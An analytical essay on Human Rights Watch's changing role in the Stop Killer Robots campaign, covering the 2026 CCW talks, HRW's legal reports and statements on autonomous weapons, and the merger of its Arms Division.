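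The majority did not get the treaty negotiations it wanted. States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reported that the talks had ended without a mandate for a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations.

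*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which also wants a treaty, so his account is not neutral, and some of what he describes happened behind closed doors. He says the majority made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. A binding protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and both were gone by half past three.

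The need for consensus among the CCW's 128 members decided the outcome. A better-organised campaign can persuade more governments, but most of those at the conference already agreed with it. It had much less influence over Russia and the United States, and no change to its staff or legal status was likely to alter that. Both countries had also opposed new rules at the 2021 review conference, when the campaign was still an unregistered coalition under Article 36. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International then urged willing states to start a process outside the CCW, and Løvold reached the same conclusion in 2026. Governments could use such a process to write a treaty without Russian or American consent, which would give the campaign's large membership more to do, but neither country would have to join the treaty.

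## What Human Rights Watch does in the campaign now, and what became of its Arms Division

HRW gave up the coordinator's post in March 2021 but has kept its seat on the Steering Committee. It is now one of more than 300 members and contributes mostly legal work. Its lawyers write reports on what a treaty should contain and comment in detail on whatever text diplomats are discussing.

Bonnie Docherty, HRW's senior arms adviser, does much of this, often with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. HRW's killer robots page lists seven statements to states between November 2024 and January 2026. Docherty delivered four and Wareham the other three.

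At these meetings HRW speaks for itself, not for the coalition, though the two usually agree. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Docherty endorsed Stop Killer Robots' earlier remarks to the chair, then said she would repeat some of its points and "add a few of our own". The campaign therefore gets a second supporting speaker, with more time for legal detail.

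HRW has also changed how it describes itself. At the 2013 launch it was the "initial coordinator", and an old HuffPost biography calls Wareham the campaign's "global coordinator". By December 2021, it was "a co-founder" in Human Rights Watch's *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference* (2021). Human Rights Watch (2025) referred to the campaign "which we co-founded", and its killer robots page uses "founding member". HRW was already a co-founder when it was coordinator, so it has mainly dropped a title it no longer holds. "Founding member" is the most modest of these descriptions, since Article 36 and Mines Action Canada could also use it.

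### Three reports with Harvard

On 1 December 2021, less than two weeks before the CCW's sixth review conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) and the Harvard clinic published *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*. The 23-page paper proposed much the same treaty as the campaign's November 2020 policy brief, so its main contribution was the legal argument for that treaty.

India, Russia and the United States said the existing laws of war were sufficient. HRW replied that the disagreement was a reason for a treaty, because one army might use a weapon that another considered illegal. That argument is a little too convenient, since HRW also cited the wide agreement among other states as a reason for a treaty. The precedent of blinding lasers helps its case more, because states banned them in 1995 despite disagreeing about whether they were already unlawful.

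HRW also argued in the paper that a machine could not recognise a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, because this can depend on tone of voice, body language and local culture. That argument has become less convincing. Rosert and Sauer had warned against relying on such claims, which become weaker as machines improve. The paper's ethical case doesn't have this problem. It relies partly on the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people where no treaty does.

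HRW took the paper to the review conference, where Gerry Simpson cited it while backing the campaign's call for a treaty. The paper had called on states to negotiate a new protocol inside the CCW or, if that failed, to start negotiations outside it as soon as possible. States did neither, and HRW's next report with the clinic was about how to start negotiations outside the CCW.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes two ways for governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. They could set up an independent process, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, or work through the UN General Assembly, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Six days after publishing it, Human Rights Watch (2022) told the CCW's annual meeting that successful processes of this kind have a common purpose, voting, clear and ambitious deadlines, and a commitment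 to including everyone. In the same speech, it supported the campaign's call for states to begin such a process.

HRW's report was well timed. The month before, 70 countries had told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that they wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits", Common Dreams reported. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons a year later, but it is hard to credit the report with this because governments and other organisations were pushing the same way. The Assembly also followed only part of HRW's advice. It took decisions by vote but never opened treaty negotiations, so the routes HRW recommended are still untested for these weapons.

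The third report, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), starts from human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war and so also covers the police. According to the report's news release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), autonomous weapons would contravene the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy. The right to remedy entitles victims to redress, which is difficult to obtain if nobody is clearly responsible for a machine's decision.

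This is the legal version of an argument the campaign had been making since its 2020 vision statement. Human Rights Watch had already borrowed some of the campaign's vocabulary. Its staff biography of Susan Aboeid lists a March 2023 article titled "Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots".

HRW published the report on 28 April 2025, two weeks before UN talks in New York. During the talks, campaigners presented it at a side event. The event notice, also headed *A hazard to human rights* (2025), listed speakers from Stop Killer Robots, HRW, Amnesty International and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and called for the two bans that the campaign wants. HRW was not alone in raising human rights. Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), a bulletin for the same talks from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, also carried an article on the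 subject.

### Statements in 2026

In January 2026 Docherty asked for substantial changes to the draft that CCW members were discussing. She wanted to add a ban on targeting people and an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. She also wanted states to restore an earlier version's requirement that the effects of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

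By 1 September the draft again contained provisions of this kind, and HRW's priorities had shifted. In HRW's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty urged states to adopt the text "in either its current form or a stronger one". The text still lacked references to international human rights law, the subject of the previous year's report, and a ban on targeting people, but she said both could "wait for negotiations".

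When the expert talks ended, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made, but accepted the text as a sufficient basis for negotiations. HRW was putting a negotiating mandate ahead of the strongest possible draft, which was a sensible compromise if a mandate was within reach. But HRW had argued in 2022 that states should leave the CCW because it was stuck, and its consensus rule had not changed.

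On 12 November, a few days before the review conference, HRW called again for a treaty. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to new military technology. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty to Restrict* (2026) reported this as a joint appeal by human rights groups and quoted a programme director at Amnesty. Docherty also spoke at the conference, which ended without the mandate HRW wanted.

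HRW has also followed the campaign into its wider mandate. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, covers systems that help people choose targets and deliberately leaves out autonomous weapons. HRW joined the campaign's call for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and added its own recommendations on testing, legal reviews and redress for victims.

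The briefing also draws on evidence and legal reasoning that a small secretariat would find hard to produce. HRW had investigated four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The laws of war require "feasible" precautions to protect civilians, and what is feasible depends partly on how much time there is. Armies are likely to say they had no time to check, but HRW argues that they cannot use this excuse if they sped up their own targeting with AI.

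### The donation page

Human Rights Watch may also have kept one financial tie to the campaign. The donation page on which it calls itself fiscal sponsor of the campaign's charitable programme was still online in June 2026.

The page may be out of date. It uses the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", which the campaign dropped in October 2021. The "Donate" link on the campaign's website, including the one above *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, leads to the campaign's own giving page. Since August 2025 the campaign has also had a working Swiss association that can receive money itself.

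None of this proves that the sponsorship has ended. HRW still used the old name after the rebrand, as in its news release of December 2021, so the name is weak evidence of the page's age. American donors also generally can't deduct gifts to a Swiss association from their taxes, which would be a good reason to keep an American sponsor. Neither organisation seems to have announced an end to the arrangement. HRW may have forgotten to remove the page, or it may still pass on an occasional gift. Any such gifts are probably far too small to give HRW influence over the campaign, since online donations were already negligible when HRW was coordinator.

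### The Arms Division

HRW's Arms Division, which had hosted the campaign, was losing its independence while the campaign was separating from HRW. HRW began working on weapons in the years just after the Cold War. Stephen Goose joined in 1993 from the Center for Defense Information, after working for the US Congress, according to HRW's *Stephen Goose*. HRW co-founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, the year states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

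The Arms Division helped bring about treaties and then checked whether governments obeyed them. Goose created Landmine Monitor, a research project that verifies compliance with the mine ban, and Wareham coordinated it for HRW in its early years. Goose was also closely involved in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, and the 2008 convention that banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When HRW convened the killer robots campaign in 2012, it relied on a department with two decades of experience in such coalitions. A political declaration on explosive weapons in towns and cities followed in 2022.

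Goose directed the Arms Division from 2002 until April 2024. He then became arms campaigns director of the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, according to his biography, which refers to the "former Arms Division." HRW does not appear to have publicly announced or explained the merger, so its date has to be inferred from job titles.

In December 2021 the Crisis and Conflict Division was still separate, and Simpson was its associate director. Aboeid's staff page, headed 12 March 2024, still lists her as coordinator of the Arms Division, although staff pages can be slow to change. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons Annual Meeting Discussion on Lethal Autonomous* (2024) shows that Wareham addressed the CCW on 14 November 2024 as deputy director of the merged division. The merger most likely happened in or around April 2024, when Goose stopped being director.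 His change of job may have prompted the merger, but he stayed at HRW, so a simple vacancy does not explain it.

### Sawyer, Wareham and Coyle

Ida Sawyer, who directs the merged division, made her career investigating abuses. She joined HRW in 2008 as a researcher in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the authorities barred her from working in 2016. She later became deputy director for Africa and, for six months in 2020, acting director of the Crisis and Conflict team. According to her current HRW biography, *Ida Sawyer*, the division works on war crimes and other serious abuses as well as disarmament.

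Disarmament belongs to the Arms Program within that division. Wareham managed it as deputy director. She had held the same rank in the Arms Division, according to an older Human Rights Watch biography. Common Dreams (2023) describes her as HRW's acting arms director in August 2023, presumably in Goose's absence. In the merged division she continued to work on killer robots, and in May 2025 she spoke about their humanitarian and ethical consequences at the New York talks. In June she wrote for the European Leadership Network against Finland's plan to leave the landmine treaty.

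She then left HRW, which now lists her as a former deputy director but gives no date or reason for her departure. By autumn 2025, HRW was advertising the vacancy for a deputy director for arms, with a deadline of 2 November. If Wareham has taken another job, she has not made it widely known.

Human Rights Watch's job advertisement, *Deputy Director, Arms*, describes a deputy who now represents HRW in the coalitions against killer robots, explosive weapons, cluster munitions and landmines. The deputy also has a role in governing these coalitions, such as a seat on the Stop Killer Robots Steering Committee. Wareham once coordinated the entire Stop Killer Robots campaign from HRW, whereas the deputy combines work on all four coalitions with managing staff, editing research and helping to run the wider division.

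Verity Coyle now has the job. She was previously Amnesty International's senior adviser on military, policing and security matters, and had worked on the Arms Trade Treaty and Stop Killer Robots, according to Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle*. HRW does not say when it appointed her. The choice is good for continuity because she knows the campaign from Amnesty, another Steering Committee member, and in 2021 she called for a process outside the CCW, as HRW did.

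### What the merger could gain and lose

The obvious benefit of the merger is that weapons lawyers and field investigators now work in the same department, which fits some of HRW's recent work. In mid-2025 HRW listed an investigation of how Russia used quadcopter drones to hunt civilians in Kherson alongside Wareham's statements to diplomats. People steer those drones, so they are not autonomous weapons, but lawyers can learn from such cases how armies use cheap drones. The advertisement also asked for someone who could use interviews, open-source data and physical evidence to argue for new rules.

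But the two groups worked together before the merger. Simpson spoke on killer robots in 2021 as an officer of the Crisis and Conflict Division, and Human Rights Watch credits Wareham as an author of a 2022 report on cluster munition attacks in Ukraine. The merger may have made such cooperation easier.

The loss of rank is better documented. Goose was executive director of a division devoted to weapons, whereas Coyle's post reports to Sawyer, who also covers wars and political crises. The deputy only helps Sawyer monitor the budget. Another listed duty is to "advocate internally for Arms Program priorities", which suggests that disarmament has to compete for attention. A sudden war could easily take precedence over a treaty that diplomats have discussed for more than a decade.

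So far there is little sign of this in HRW's work on killer robots. *A Hazard to Human Rights* came out about a year after the merger, and Docherty continued to address the CCW throughout 2026. Funding is harder to judge because HRW does not appear to publish a separate budget for the Arms Program.
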